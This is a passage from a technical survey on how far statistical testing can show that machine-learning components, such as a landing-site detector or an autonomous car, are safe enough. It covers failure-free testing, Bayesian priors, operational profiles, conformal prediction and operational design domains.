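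Developers usually repair a failing program and continue testing it. A reliability-growth model then extrapolates from the lengthening gaps between failures to the failure rate of the repaired program. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed the first few bugs. At ten inputs a second, the flight requirement is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. A straight line through the logarithms of the data predicted that the program would meet this requirement once programmers had removed 23 bugs, and that the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. Across the six programs, the predicted wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even assuming that the trend continued perfectly.

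Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing brings diminishing returns because the faults that often cause failures show up early and programmers remove them first, leaving faults that cause failures less often and are harder to find. In one command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose by a factor of 3.7 between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose by a factor of almost 12. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

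Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems that testers can run faster than in normal use. The length of the test depends on how many inputs the system handles during a mission and how long each one takes to test. If testing an input takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing to meet their requirement. A system that receives one input a minute needs 1,900 years, one an hour 32 years, one a day 1.3 years, and one a month 16 days. They called these figures optimistic because a slow system usually does more computing per input and testers also have to check whether each answer is right.

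The decision to land or abort fits this exception better than a flight-control loop does. If engineers could simulate an approach in ten seconds, 3 million approaches would take about a year on one computer, or three to four days on a hundred. Completing that many without a failure would be enough to claim a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per landing. The test is therefore practical, provided that the simulated images are close enough to the images the camera will capture.

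Butler and Finelli saw only two options for flight controls, both unappealing to them. Engineers could lower the requirement to a level that tests can confirm, or give up trying to measure whether software meets it. Building the system from several separately written programs doesn't avoid this choice, because the programs may fail together and engineers would have to measure how often they do.

### Even odds of surviving as long again

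The 3/n rule leaves out everything engineers knew about the component before testing. A Bayesian assessor expresses that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results to get a posterior.

Littlewood and Strigini asked what an assessor with no prior knowledge could conclude from t₀ hours without a failure. They represented ignorance by giving every failure rate λ the same weight. A system with rate λ survives t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀), so after the test the weight on each rate is proportional to that quantity. Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over all the rates gives

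P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If the future period t equals the failure-free period already observed, t₀, the probability of no failure is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. The chance that it lasts another 10 hours is 99 per cent, and the chance that it lasts another million is about 0.1 per cent. Engineers would have to run it for a billion hours without failure to have an even chance that it lasts another billion.

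Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is rather unrealistic, because engineers nearly always know something about a system before they test it. So they worked out what an assessor must have believed before the test to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the system has even odds of lasting another million. In one of their solutions, the assessor already gave the system a 45.8 per cent chance of lasting a million hours, and the test raised this to 50 per cent. In another, the starting figure was 49.9 per cent. Very high confidence after a short test thus comes almost entirely from the confidence the assessor had before it.

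That earlier confidence also needs evidence, and a developer's record seldom provides enough. If the last n products from a development method all met an ultra-reliability target, and the assessor initially knew nothing about how good the method was, the probability that the next product meets the target is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight therefore leave a one-in-ten chance that the next product misses it. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such a record with a long failure-free test helps, but not dramatically.

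Twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They considered their basic message still valid and noted that requirements had become even stricter in some fields. The protection system of a proposed British reactor needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per demand, a hundred times lower than the requirement for its predecessor at the Sizewell B plant. Cheap, fast computers had made it possible to run far more tests on emulated systems, and the main doubt had shifted from the number of tests to the equipment that runs them and the test oracle, the means by which testers decide whether an output is correct.

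If the oracle that judges whether each test passed is untrustworthy, a long run of successes can lower confidence in a system. Littlewood's 2007 lecture describes a model in which an assessor begins 99.6 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. After more than 17,000 tests without a failure, the assessor's confidence drops to 66.8 per cent, because the run might mean that the system is very good but might also mean that the oracle can't recognise a failure. This matters for learned components because people label the images used to test a detector. If the labellers overlook a man in grey on grey concrete, the detector can overlook him too, and the test won't count it as an error.

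The retrospective also corrects the common misreading that the original paper set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, often given as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. Littlewood and Strigini never proposed such a limit, and they call the idea of a single limit for all systems absurd. What an assessor can show depends on the system and the money available for testing. If they rewrote the paper, they would put more emphasis on how confident an assessor is in a claim, and on the probability that a program has no faults at all. Careful verification is evidence that a small program has no faults, but it is hard to see what would be evidence of this for a detector that already makes mistakes on its test images.

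### Comparing a vehicle with human drivers

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report on how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show at 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

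Showing that the cars are better than people takes much longer, because a tester has to tell two small rates apart. Let λ₀ be the human rate and λ₁ the lower rate that the developer hopes for. The number of miles is approximately

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

The constant 1.645 keeps the chance of wrongly declaring the cars safer at 5 per cent, and 0.842 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement. If the cars are 20 per cent safer, the formula gives 11.3 billion miles, which the same fleet would take more than 500 years to drive. At the improved rate, about 99 people would die during the test. If the cars are only 5 per cent safer, the distance is 215 billion miles.

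| What the test must show at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures seen | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

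Kalra and Paddock consider even these figures optimistic because they treated the human rate as fixed and known. Many crashes go unreported, and the death rate had fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock were asking what developers could prove before release, and they assumed a fleet of 100 cars. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, one contributor asked why they had not assumed 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year. Such a fleet would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. This is a fair point about the arithmetic, and robotaxi companies do collect much of their mileage in service. But a fleet of that size is already carrying the public, so its record can't help a regulator decide whether to allow it on the road.

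The table shows that common events take fewer test miles to assess than rare ones. A company with 100 cars can drive 1.6 million miles in a month, so it could learn fairly quickly whether its cars crash more often than human drivers do, long before it could draw any statistical conclusions about deaths.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

In the same mailing-list discussion, Strigini objected that the RAND calculation assumes an assessor knows nothing about a car except how far it has driven. Nobody would develop a vehicle without first taking plenty of precautions, and the assessment should take those into account. But they are hard to turn into a prior. Bayesian formulas need a complete probability distribution over failure rates, and an engineer who picks a convenient curve adds assumptions that no evidence supports. With few or no failures in the data, the conclusion can depend heavily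 on those assumptions.

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this because the assessor has to state only part of the prior, for example "I am 90 per cent confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000". Infinitely many distributions fit such a statement. The assessor finds the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test and reports that figure. Zhao and colleagues proved that this worst distribution always puts all its weight on two failure rates, which makes the calculation short.

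Suppose the builders of a landing-site detector want to claim with 95 per cent confidence that it fails on fewer than 1 approach in 1,000. Before testing, they are 90 per cent confident that it meets a stricter design goal of 1 failure in 10,000 approaches. In the worst case consistent with that belief, there is a 90 per cent chance that the detector fails on 1 approach in 10,000, only just meeting the goal, and a 10 per cent chance that it fails on 1 in 1,000, only just missing the claim.

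The prior odds in favour of the good detector are 9 to 1, and 95 per cent confidence means odds of 19 to 1. Each approach without a failure is slightly more likely with the good detector, and multiplies the odds by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009. The builders need the odds to grow by a factor of 19/9, or 2.11:

1.0009ⁿ = 2.11, so n ≈ 830 approaches

This compares with 3,000 approaches under the 3/n rule. The same calculation gives about 3,270 approaches if prior confidence is 50 per cent, and about 5,700 if it is 10 per cent. Developers who can justify high confidence can therefore test less, while doubtful developers must test more than the classical rule requires.

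Zhao and colleagues applied this method to the RAND example. With 90 per cent prior confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, an assessor needs 69 million miles without a death to show that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. With 10 per cent prior confidence, the distance is 476 million miles, compared with RAND's 275 million. Failures greatly increase the distance required. In an example with 43 deaths, the conservative calculation required 79 billion miles, while the classical one required 5 billion. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stronger than the design goal, because the assessor's partial prior gives no reason to believe the car is safer than that.

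The method is reliable only if the 90 per cent prior is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers could base it on simple safety subsystems that contain no machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional means. They say that justifying priors strong enough for the safety levels people want from cars is an unsolved problem. A 90 per cent figure based on the developer's enthusiasm would shorten the test just as much as one based on proof, so a regulator has more reason to check the prior than the arithmetic.

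Test records also need enough detail to distinguish types of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record when a classifier failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. They found that assessors who tried to use such data cautiously could still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A landing-site log would have this flaw if it counted needless detours and failures to detect people together.

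Salako and Muhammad also describe a way to use modest evidence, which Bishop and colleagues call confidence bootstrapping. A developer first releases a few vehicles for a period short enough that existing evidence supports a prediction of safe operation. If nothing goes wrong, the extra experience supports a somewhat larger or longer release. Short steps are easier to justify because, under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 1,000 failure-free hours give a 99 per cent chance of no failure in the next 10. But the risk from many small steps adds up, and someone has to be willing to halt the rollout.

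### What retraining does to the evidence

Each of these calculations assumes that the component stays unchanged throughout the trials, but developers often change learned components. If the DLR team retrained its detector after 3,000 failure-free approaches, the training algorithm could alter weights throughout the network, and engineers could not identify an unchanged part to which the earlier results still applied. Under a strict application of the 3/n rule, they would have to reset n to zero.

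Frequent retraining would then limit the reliability a developer can claim. A component that gets new weights every 30 days accumulates at most 720 hours per unit between changes, which supports a bound of about 4 × 10⁻³ failures per hour. A fleet of 1,000 units could reach about 4 × 10⁻⁶, but only at the end of the 30 days, when the next update replaces the weights.

Developers retrain a component to improve it, and they usually have some reason to expect that it has improved. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can raise a program's failure rate by any amount, and that the only way to become confident in a repair seems to be to run the program for a long time without seeing a failure caused by it. Growth models don't solve this problem. Zhao and colleagues fitted several to 528 disengagements, occasions when a human driver took over from one of Waymo's test cars, over 51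 months. After correction for past errors, most of the models predicted that the cars would typically go another 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next disengagement. The researchers consider such forecasts useful for planning tests, but point out that the latest change could have broken the trend, even making failures far more frequent, and that the forecasts would not reflect this until the next failure.

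Discarding the whole record seems too harsh when the change was small. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced…*, developed a conservative Bayesian method for using an old system's history to assess its replacement. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, observe that existing practice often reuses past evidence in full or discards it, and they calculate partial credit instead. The assessor states how confident they are that the new situation is no worse than the old one. In the paper's example, with 90 per cent confidence, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old situation count as about 120 from the new one.

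That ratio of roughly eight to one comes from a mild change, in which the same car with the same software moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Statistics on weather and traffic can support the belief that conditions there are no worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the software for future work. For a retrained network, the assessor would need grounds for believing that the new version is no worse at anything that matters. A higher average score doesn't provide them, because a detector could get better at detecting people in crowds but worse at detecting people lying down.

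A component can also change without retraining. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists what an assessor of a language-model service has tested: the weights, standing instructions, filters, retrieved documents and the way the provider routes requests. It recommends that every claim specify the version it covers and the changes that call for a new assessment. An operator who rents a model may not learn that the provider has made such a change, and would then keep counting trials of the old version as evidence about the new one.

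### Uses that need only moderate reliability

The discouraging figures all concern extremely rare failures. Butler and Finelli reserved the term "ultrareliability" for failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour and called rates from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ "moderate". Testing is practical for rates near 10⁻³. Littlewood adds that even critical systems rarely have ultra-high reliability requirements.

Littlewood's example is the protection system at Sizewell B, which needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand. It combined a software-based primary system with a hard-wired secondary one. The software was initially required to achieve 10⁻⁴. Regulators were not confident enough in that figure but accepted 10⁻³, and they licensed the plant after judging the secondary system to be ten times better than they had thought. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 representative demands without a failure support 10⁻³ at 95 per cent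 confidence. That figure was enough for the software only because the plant had a second system, and multiplying the two systems' failure probabilities is valid only if they fail independently. Licensing was still very costly.

Other tasks can tolerate more failures. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot could reduce risk because human surgeons make mistakes fairly often. Zhao and colleagues consider vehicles that inspect offshore rigs. Given strong prior confidence, their method calls for fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles to support a requirement of 10⁻³ failures per mile. For tasks like these, the amount of testing required is not a reason to reject a learned component.

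Whether a failure probability of 10⁻³ is low enough depends on how often the component has to get something right and what happens when it doesn't. A detector that processed 15 frames a second and failed on one in 1,000 would make a mistake about once a minute. If it instead missed the person on one occupied pad in 1,000, and pads were occupied on one approach in 1,000, an aircraft without a second sensor would descend towards someone about once in a million approaches. Testers could establish the detector's miss rate with 3,000 failure-free approaches to occupied pads. How often pads are occupied depends on the vertiport, and an operator who removed the fence could make that ten times more frequent without changing the detector.

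## Why a test score does not set an operating boundary

A test score also depends on how often each situation occurs, although developers usually quote it as if it described the component alone.

### One component, many error rates

Suppose engineers sort everything a component will meet into situations that do not overlap, such as day and night. Situation i makes up a share fᵢ of all cases, and the component gets a share eᵢ of those cases wrong. Its overall error rate is then

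E = f₁e₁ + f₂e₂ + … = Σ fᵢeᵢ

The error rates eᵢ depend on the component, while the shares fᵢ, which engineers call the operational profile, depend on where, when and how people use it. A test set has its own profile, which depends on who collected the images and why. A test score therefore depends on both the component and the test set's profile.

Take an invented detector that errs on 0.1% of daytime images and 5% of night images:

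2% of cases at night: 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% ≈ 0.2%

40% of cases at night: 0.60 × 0.1% + 0.40 × 5% ≈ 2.1%

The developer could truthfully report an error rate of 0.2%, but an operator who often flies on winter evenings would see about ten times as many errors from the same network.

An operator who knows both rates can calculate the overall error for any mix as 0.1% plus 4.9% times the share of night cases. A claim of "at most 0.5%" holds as long as no more than about 8% of approaches take place at night. That limit is an operating boundary, and nobody could have calculated it from the 0.2% score alone. Someone who knew only that score and the 2% share of night scenes in the test images could conclude that the night error rate was at most 10%. If 0.1% of the images showed snow, the detector could have failed on every one of them and still scored 0.2%.

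A model's measured error rate can vary widely with the questions it is asked. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's questions resembled the first test and the rest resembled the second, the model would get 87% right. With an even split, it would get 73% right. The mixes of questions in that evaluation were illustrative, because nobody had measured what real users asked.

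The way developers train these components makes the problem worse. Learning algorithms usually minimise the average error over the training data, and the National Academies report explains that they tend to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a component and the data it meets in use. When a shift makes rare cases common, the component meets more of the inputs it handles worst. The report's example is a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then installed in a hospital that treats mostly veterans or people from rural areas.

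### A better average can be more dangerous

An error rate counts every mistake equally. To estimate risk, engineers also need the harm hᵢ that a mistake causes in each situation:

Risk = Σ fᵢeᵢhᵢ

Suppose that the pad is occupied on one approach in 1,000, that a needless detour causes 1 unit of harm, and that descending onto a person causes 10,000. Two invented detectors compare as follows.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
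|---|---|---|
| False alarms on empty pads | 1% | 0.1% |
| Misses on occupied pads | 0.1% | 10% |
| Overall error rate | 1.0% | 0.11% |
| Descents towards a person | 1 in a million approaches | 1 in 10,000 approaches |
| Expected harm per approach | 0.02 | 1.0 |

Detector B makes about a ninth as many errors but causes 50 times as much harm. A developer who chose on overall accuracy would choose B.

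The National Academies report recommends setting a separate error target for each scenario, with lower targets where mistakes do more harm. It also proposes benchmark datasets that divide a task into scenarios and state the severity of harm in each. Developers would then have to keep risk below a tolerance across a range of possible profiles. But a component that has to cope with every profile in the range may be extremely conservative and so perform poorly. Someone also has to choose the range, and that choice sets part of an operating boundary.

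### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, is a good reply to the complaint about averages. It lets a component attach a range or set of possible answers to each output, and it guarantees how often that range or set will contain the true answer, without any assumption about the shape of the data or the quality of the model.

Suppose a network estimates how far the nearest person is from the centre of the pad. The engineers want a range that contains the true distance 95% of the time. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the simplest version of the method:

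1. The engineers split their labelled images in two and train the network on the first part.
2. For each image in the second part, the calibration set, they compute the residual, which is the gap between the estimated and the true distance.
3. They sort the n residuals from smallest to largest and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the share of errors they will accept. With 999 images and α = 0.05, this is the 950th.
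4. For each new image, they report the estimate plus or minus that residual. If the 950th residual is 4 metres and the estimate is 12 metres, the range is 8 to 16 metres.

The guarantee follows from ranking the new image's residual among the 999 old ones. If the new image is drawn in the same way as the others, its residual is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 95% chance of ranking 950th or lower. This argument doesn't depend on the network, so the guarantee holds even for a bad network, which produces wide ranges. The method also works for labels. A detector could output "empty", "occupied" or both, and the aircraft would land only if the output was "empty" alone.

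Low values of α require a lot of calibration data. To get a finite range, engineers need at least 999 calibration images if they accept one error in 1,000, and about a million if they accept one in a million. Failure-free testing requires similarly large amounts of data.

The phrase "the same kind of draw" refers to exchangeability. Data points are exchangeable if every ordering of them has the same joint probability, as with cards in a shuffled deck. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, but a winter approach is not exchangeable with the summer flights used for calibration. Conformal prediction does not assume a particular distribution, but it does assume that the calibration data and the data encountered in use come from the same one. The National Academies report notes that calibration requires comparatively little data, provided the data match what the component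 will encounter after deployment as closely as possible.

Statisticians have weakened the condition. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that a modified method loses only a little coverage when the condition is mildly violated. Coverage is the share of cases in which the range contains the truth, and it falls, for example, if outcomes become more variable over time. For data that arrive in sequence, such as video frames, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) proves a coverage guarantee of the nominal 95% minus several error terms. To use such results, an engineer has to limit how far the operating data may differ from the calibration data, which again requires a boundary.

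Even when exchangeability holds, the 95% is an average over all cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions can be right 95% of the time overall and never right for patients under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients.

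The same can happen at a vertiport where 2% of approaches take place at night. A method can reach 95% coverage there by being right on 96.9% of daytime approaches and none of the night ones. If night approaches then rose to 40% of the total, coverage would fall to about 58%.

Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee 95% coverage for every possible input and still produce useful ranges. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier proof that any method with such a guarantee must produce ranges of infinite expected length at almost every input, apart from inputs that recur with positive probability. Unless engineers assume that nearby inputs behave alike, they cannot rule out a sudden change at exactly the input in question.

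Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. An engineer can always meet it by raising overall coverage to 1 − αδ, where α is the 5% failure rate allowed in each group, because a group would then still have 95% coverage even if every failure fell within it. Overall coverage has to be 99.5% for groups of at least 10%, and 99.9% for groups as small as night approaches, which make up 2%. The ranges can then be very wide, and the paper's main theorem shows that no method can do substantially better.

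Engineers can get coverage guarantees for specific groups of inputs. For example, they could calibrate the network separately on day and night images and get 95% coverage in each, given enough images of both. Barber and colleagues construct a method that provides coverage for a restricted class of groups, such as patients who resemble one another. But someone has to choose the groups before calibration, so a group that nobody thought of, such as people wearing grey against grey concrete, gets no guarantee of its own.

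### Estimating the profile cell by cell

Another reply is to accept the weighted sum and try to calculate it. Dong, Huang and colleagues do this in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* by dividing the space of possible inputs into small cells. For each cell i, they estimate the probability Opᵢ that the next input falls in that cell and the probability λᵢ that the classifier gets an input there wrong. The overall failure probability is Σ Opᵢλᵢ.

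The method is demonstrated on a challenge posed by the rail company Siemens Mobility, in which a classifier assigns one of two labels to points in a square.

1. They make the cells smaller than the estimated distance within which the true label stays the same, so that each cell should have one correct label. This gives 250 × 250 cells.
2. They estimate how often inputs fall in each cell by centring a small, smooth bump on every data point and adding the bumps together.
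3. They draw random points in each cell and count how many the classifier labels wrongly. If a cell contains no data, they take the classifier's own majority answer as the correct label. If it contains data with both labels, they set its error rate to 100%.
4. They multiply, add, and carry the uncertainty of each estimate through to the total.

They also tried the method on two other artificial datasets of the same kind.

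| Dataset | Error on test data | Average over cells, all counted equally | Average weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the Siemens challenge, weighting mistakes by how often each input occurs in use raised the estimated error rate by almost two thirds, because the classifier made most of its mistakes near the middle of the square input space, where inputs were most common.

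The weighted estimates are all lower than the test error, by a factor of almost ten for the sparse data. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' robustness, meaning that small changes to an input seldom changed the predicted label. The rule for empty cells is probably another reason. In a cell without data, the classifier's own vote determines which label counts as correct, so the method records no error if the classifier is consistently wrong there. The gap is widest where data are sparse, which fits this explanation. If it is right, the method underestimates error most in the regions where engineers have the least data.

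Images have too many dimensions for a complete grid, so Dong and colleagues use a second network to compress each image to a few numbers. They estimate the profile in the compressed space and test the classifier only around a random sample of images. In one case study, a simulated underwater vehicle had to recognise six objects in a tank, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the vehicle's docking cage. The profile was fairly flat, so weighting by use changed the result little. Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to provoke mistakes, made the detector more robust, and its estimated reliability rose with it.

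A second study used a real ground vehicle that recognised five traffic signs. Adversarial training cut its detector's mean average precision, a common accuracy score, from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness and make the component less reliable.

The method rests on seven stated assumptions. Some are technical, such as that inputs are spread evenly within a cell and that the classifier does better than chance in every cell. The most important one here is that the dataset reflects the operational profile. Dong and colleagues concede that this may not hold, because developers usually collect training data with similar numbers of each kind of object, whatever the proportions in use. If a training set for the underwater vehicle had as many pictures of docking cages as of pipes, it would not show how often the vehicle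 encountered either on a real mission.

Engineers can at least state how uncertain they are about the profile. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses groups of language models working together, estimates the profile from a usage log and reports a range for each share instead of one figure. Suppose a log of 100 approaches contains 2 at night, and the assessor gives prior uncertainty the weight of 2 further approaches. The paper's statistical model then puts the night share between 2/102 and 4/102, or about 2% and 4%, which puts the invented detector's overall error between 0.2% and 0.3%. The range accounts for the shortness of the log, but not for later changes in use, such as an operator deciding to fly in the evenings.

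### From a safety target to a required score

These methods estimate how reliable a given component is. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, instead starts with a safety target and works out what score the component needs. The example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The pilots remain the main safeguard, so an earlier safety assessment classed a missing warning as minor, with an acceptable rate of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

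That assessment used a fault tree, a diagram of how part failures combine into a system failure, to allocate part of this allowance to missed signs. Pai then accounts for the number of signs per flight and the length of a flight, and arrives at a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. Aviation engineers normally leave software out of such calculations, but Pai points out that a fixed network still has a failure probability because its inputs occur with certain frequencies.

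The camera supplies 12 images in the time available, and the system gives a warning if the network detects the sign in at least 6. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If each image has the same miss probability p, independently of the others, the probability of failure is

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ(1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses one sign in ten per image is thus good enough on this calculation, which few people would have guessed from the safety target.

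To check that the measured miss rate is close to the true one, Pai uses a standard inequality that requires (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) independent samples, where ε is the tolerated difference and δ the chance of exceeding it. Pai takes half of the 0.024 gap between 0.124 and 0.1 as a safety margin. With ε = 0.012 and δ = 0.001, the test needs 26,393 images from a representative distribution.

The weak point is the assumption that images fail independently, because near-identical images of the same sign tend to fail together. In the extreme case, the network misses either all 12 images or none. It could then meet the required failure rate of 0.1 per image exactly and still fail on one taxi operation in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

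Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and assumes independence only to set requirements, not to verify them. Verification has to use realistic sequences and check the limit per taxi operation as well as the miss rate per image. By the 3/n rule, checking the per-operation limit would take about 15,000 taxi operations without a failure. That number is practical, but the per-image score, though convenient, cannot replace testing whole sequences.

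The derivation also leaves out false alarms and assumes that nothing in view looks like a "No Entry" sign. It depends on a well-defined, validated operational design domain (ODD) to draw the data from, and on a period over which the distribution of inputs stays stable. The required score follows from the maximum taxiing speed, the pilots' reaction time, the number of signs on a typical route and the role of the pilots. Engineers would have to derive a different score for another airport, or for an aircraft with automatic braking and no pilot.

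### Consistency in current models

Recent language models' scores can change a lot even when the questions stay much the same. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading companies on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four close variants.

On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly. When Kelly and colleagues gave credit only for being right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants in a family, the same models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five could solve every family when one success in several attempts was enough, so they were able to do the tasks but did not do them reliably.

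The single-try score is relevant for a person who asks one question and checks the answer, but an automated process that repeats a task all day, with small variations and nobody checking, should be judged by the consistency score. Which score matters depends on the use as well as on how often each kind of question comes up.

The errors were also concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped far less with visual perception than with text. An operator who wanted to use such a model to check pictures of landing pads would learn little from an average score across all 20 task categories.

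The 96% to 98% figure also does not measure how often these models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it produces a mix of questions that no user would ask. The models' error rate on ordinary easy questions is probably lower, but we cannot tell from the exam how much lower.

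### Which version of the argument holds

Pai's calculation shows how an error rate can contribute to a safety argument once engineers have fixed the system, the task and the conditions. Medicine has also long relied on statistical evidence for a stated use. The strong version of the argument against test scores, that a frequency can never support a safety claim about a learned component, therefore goes too far.

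The weak version of the argument is that an error rate can't support a safety claim until someone specifies which cases it covers and how often they occur. None of the replies refutes this. Conformal prediction needs exchangeable data, Dong and colleagues' method needs a dataset that reflects use, and Pai's needs a validated operational design domain (ODD). Each method can provide evidence for a claim within a boundary, but someone has to supply the boundary first.

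A developer can also set the boundary by sampling, without listing conditions. For example, they could draw test cases at random from all approaches to one vertiport over a year. The resulting error rate would be meaningful even if nobody had described the weather, the light or the clothes people wore, because the sampling itself fixes the profile. Salako and Muhammad similarly assume that the operational records they use to assess a vehicle's classifier come from a stable profile and a fixed slice of operation. But the error rate applies only while conditions stay the same, and without a description of those conditions, nobody can tell whether a change such as new floodlights would invalidate it.

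Developers who cannot predict the profile can instead make a claim about each situation separately. For the invented detector, "at most 5% errors, by day or by night" holds whatever the operator's timetable. This claim is 25 times weaker than the 0.2% on the original test because the developers do not know how often the aircraft will fly at night. Neither figure covers snow if the test images contained none.

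## How operating boundaries are written for machine-learning components

Someone has to decide whether a detector's operating boundary includes snow before anyone can test the detector in snow. If a component has no boundary, developers can derive one top-down from the aircraft or car that will use it, or derive one from recorded data. Aviation has a detailed top-down method.

### From the aircraft down to the data

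The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) notes in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning that aviation engineers already record the conditions in which a product should work, but not formally enough for AI. The paper describes learning assurance, which does for learned components what development assurance does for ordinary software. Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, that the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, and that it works well enough on new and disturbed inputs.

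Engineers refine the operational domain of the whole system into an operational design domain (ODD) for the machine-learning component, because a system-level description such as "good weather" is usually too coarse for choosing data. EASA treats a correct and complete ODD as a prerequisite for adequate datasets. People who think the world is too complex to specify would object that an ODD cannot be complete.

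Developers must then derive data requirements from the ODD, and the AMLAS guidance by Hawkins and colleagues shows the intermediate steps. In their driving example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near it, in their correct positions. Developers translate this into a measurable requirement that each box the network outputs be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian. They add performance requirements, such as locating a feature to within 5 pixels, and robustness requirements, such as detecting people in any pose and throughout a defined range of lighting.

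Hawkins and colleagues then ask for data requirements of four kinds. The landing-site examples in this table are invented.

| Property of the data | Example in AMLAS | Counterpart for the landing-site detector |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | X-ray images representative of the machines that UK hospitals use | Images from the air taxi's own camera, 20 to 50 metres above the pad |
| Completeness | Driving images from all times of day, in sun, cloud, headlights and street lighting | Images at every height band, with high and low sun, on wet and dry surfaces |
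| Accuracy | Labels that place each pedestrian at the point of the body nearest the road | Boxes around the whole person, including anyone partly behind a luggage trolley |
| Balance | Enough patients of each sex | Enough children, people lying down and people in grey |

Neglecting any of these can make a model much worse. Hawkins and colleagues cite a medical study in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after three retinal specialists settled their disagreements over the labels instead of taking a majority vote. They also cite DeepMind's model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from male patients, although doctors would use it for women too.

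A balanced dataset does not reflect the operational profile, so a developer may need a balanced dataset for training and a separate one with realistic proportions for estimating the error rate.

Hawkins and colleagues also warn against leaving the requirements implicit in the data. A dataset contains few examples of rare events such as accidents, so safety engineers still need concrete requirements for them.

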